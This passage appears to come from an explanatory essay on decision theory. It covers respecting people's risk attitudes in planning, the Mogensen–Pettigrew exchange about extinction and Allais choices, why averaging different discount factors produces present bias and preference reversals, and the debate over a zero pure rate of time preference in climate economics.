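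Richard Pettigrew applied similar reasoning to human extinction. Humanity's survival is a gamble that might turn out terribly, so a cautious enough planner who wants to maximise total welfare might prefer extinction. Pettigrew takes this as a reason to distrust arguments that derive priorities from such theories.

Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, argues that respect for people's attitudes doesn't support either conclusion. His argument begins with two living people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who both make Allais's choices. A planner picks one of two plans, and one of 100 tickets decides what they receive:

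| Plan | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plan: Afryea | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| First plan: Beom-seok | $0 | $5M | $0 |
| Second plan: Afryea | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| Second plan: Beom-seok | $1M | $1M | $0 |

Afryea prefers the first plan because it gives her $1 million for certain. Beom-seok prefers it too, because he would rather have a 10% chance of $5 million than an 11% chance of $1 million. But whichever ticket comes up, the two plans pay the same pair of sums. A planner who applies a risk attitude to the total is therefore indifferent between them, however cautious she is. Mogensen thinks a planner who respects people's attitudes has to choose the first plan, so she must work out what each person's prospects are worth to them before adding anything up.

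Pettigrew replies that a planner has to justify only her choice of risk function to the people affected, not every decision she makes with it. On this view, she may be indifferent between the plans as long as her risk function reflects their attitudes. Mogensen finds it hard to see how ignoring a preference that both people share could count as respecting them.

Buchak also uses her theory in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* to argue that the interests of the worse off should count for more, because people who didn't know which position in society they would occupy should choose cautiously. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) similarly objects that her method can recommend choices that go against everyone's preferences. In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman (2025) rejects her assumption that people in this situation should reason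 as if they had an equal chance of being anyone.

A planner cannot start with each person's prospects when a decision affects who will exist. Suppose a policy gives a woman an even chance of being born and living at a welfare level of 60. To value this gamble for her, the planner needs a number for the case in which she never exists. Some philosophers use zero, which Mogensen finds incredible because someone who doesn't exist has no level of welfare at all. The planner could count only people who are certain to exist, but that would leave out most of the distant future. The planner could also go back to applying a risk attitude to total welfare, which is well defined in every outcome, but the two plans above show that this can override what every affected person wants.

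The attitudes of people who may never live can't justify caution about the far future, but someone can still favour it for other reasons, for instance because she thinks disasters deserve extra weight whoever suffers them. The objection doesn't affect a cautious default for an assistant whose users already exist.

### Averaging people's patience

Combining several people's attitudes to delay causes trouble even when nothing is uncertain. Suppose an assistant manages a shared project for two people. One has a discount factor of 0.9 per step and the other 0.5, and the assistant gives their valuations equal weight. A result t steps away then has the weight

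W(t) = ½(0.9ᵗ + 0.5ᵗ)

The weight falls 30% in the first step, from 1 to 0.7, but only about 10% between steps 10 and 11, from 0.175 to 0.157. No single discount factor can produce both falls. The impatient person's valuation shrinks so quickly that after a few steps the average almost entirely reflects the patient person's.

This leads to the preference reversal seen in hyperbolic discounting. If the project can deliver a benefit of 100 now or 130 at the next step, the assistant values the later one at 91 and takes the 100. If the same two benefits are 10 and 11 steps away, it values them at 17.5 and 20.4 and plans to wait for the 130. When step 10 arrives, it averages again and takes the 100 instead. Neither person ever reverses in this way, because the patient one always prefers the 130 and the impatient one always prefers the 100.

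Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv showed in 2014 that adding up the utilities of people with different discount factors always produces a bias towards the present. They also asked people in a laboratory to choose for others. About three quarters of these planners were biased towards the present, and fewer than 2% were consistent over time. In 2015 they proved a more general result. Any method of combining such preferences that respects unanimous agreement must be inconsistent, unless it simply follows one person. (Their consistency condition is a form of stationarity.)

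The formula for W(t) has the same form as an average over two possible hazard rates. An agent that doesn't know its hazard rate learns about it from each step it survives. But the passing of time is no evidence that the impatient person was wrong, so at step 10 she can fairly ask for an equal say again.

The assistant can avoid reversing its earlier plans if it fixes the weights at the start and lets them shrink from that date. By step 10, however, the patient person has 99.7% of the influence over new decisions. The assistant also has to keep track of how far each person's weight has shrunk, since a copy that started at step 10 would count them equally. Pitis proved a related result for reinforcement learning in 2023. Given some plausible axioms, no Markov reward can combine several Markov rewards with different discount factors. His remedy gives the agent a memory, which takes one extra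 parameter for each objective.

The assistant doesn't need to average the two people's discount factors if it can serve them separately. Suppose $100 arrives now and another $100 at the next step. Splitting each payment equally is worth $95 to the patient person and $75 to the impatient one. If the impatient person instead gets $90 now, and the patient one gets $10 now and all of the next payment, the arrangement is worth $100 to the patient person and $90 to the impatient one, so both are better off. The problem of combining discount factors remains for results that people have to share, such as a dam or a research programme.

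### Should society be impatient at all?

When the people affected live at different times, a planner also has to decide whether to count later people's welfare for less. Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments was "ethically indefensible". He thought that a society's rate of pure time preference should be zero, because happiness is worth the same whenever it occurs. A planner who accepts this can still discount money for expected growth, as the Ramsey rule does.

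The discount rate on future welfare makes a large difference over long periods. In his 2006 review of climate economics for the British government, Nicholas Stern used 0.1% a year, and only to allow for the chance of human extinction. William Nordhaus has used 1.5%, partly so that his models fit the returns people accept in markets. Welfare a century away keeps about 90% of its weight at Stern's rate and 22% at Nordhaus's.

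One of the main objections to a zero rate is that people alive now would have to sacrifice too much. In a simple economy where all income comes from savings that earn a constant return, a planner with no pure time preference should save a share 1/η of income forever, with η as in the Ramsey rule. That is half of income if η = 2. Kenneth Arrow thought that people couldn't be morally required to make such sacrifices and that they may give their own generation some priority. Defenders of a zero rate can answer that a higher η lowers the required savings, to a quarter of income if η = 4, and that loyalty to one's own generation is no reason to prefer strangers in 200 years to strangers in 300. Koopmans's difficulties with endless futures are a further objection, but they don't arise for a plan with a fixed end.

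Economists still disagree about the rate of pure time preference. In a survey of about 200 experts on discounting, published by Moritz Drupp and his colleagues in 2018, the most common answer was zero, but the median was 0.5% and the mean 1.1%.

Nordhaus's approach somewhat resembles the proxy model because it takes the discount rate from how people behave. That is reasonable for an assistant that manages one user's savings, since she is the one who will have less later if she is impatient now. It is harder to justify for a system that plans flood defences, because the people who would be harmed by today's impatience had no part in the behaviour it copies.
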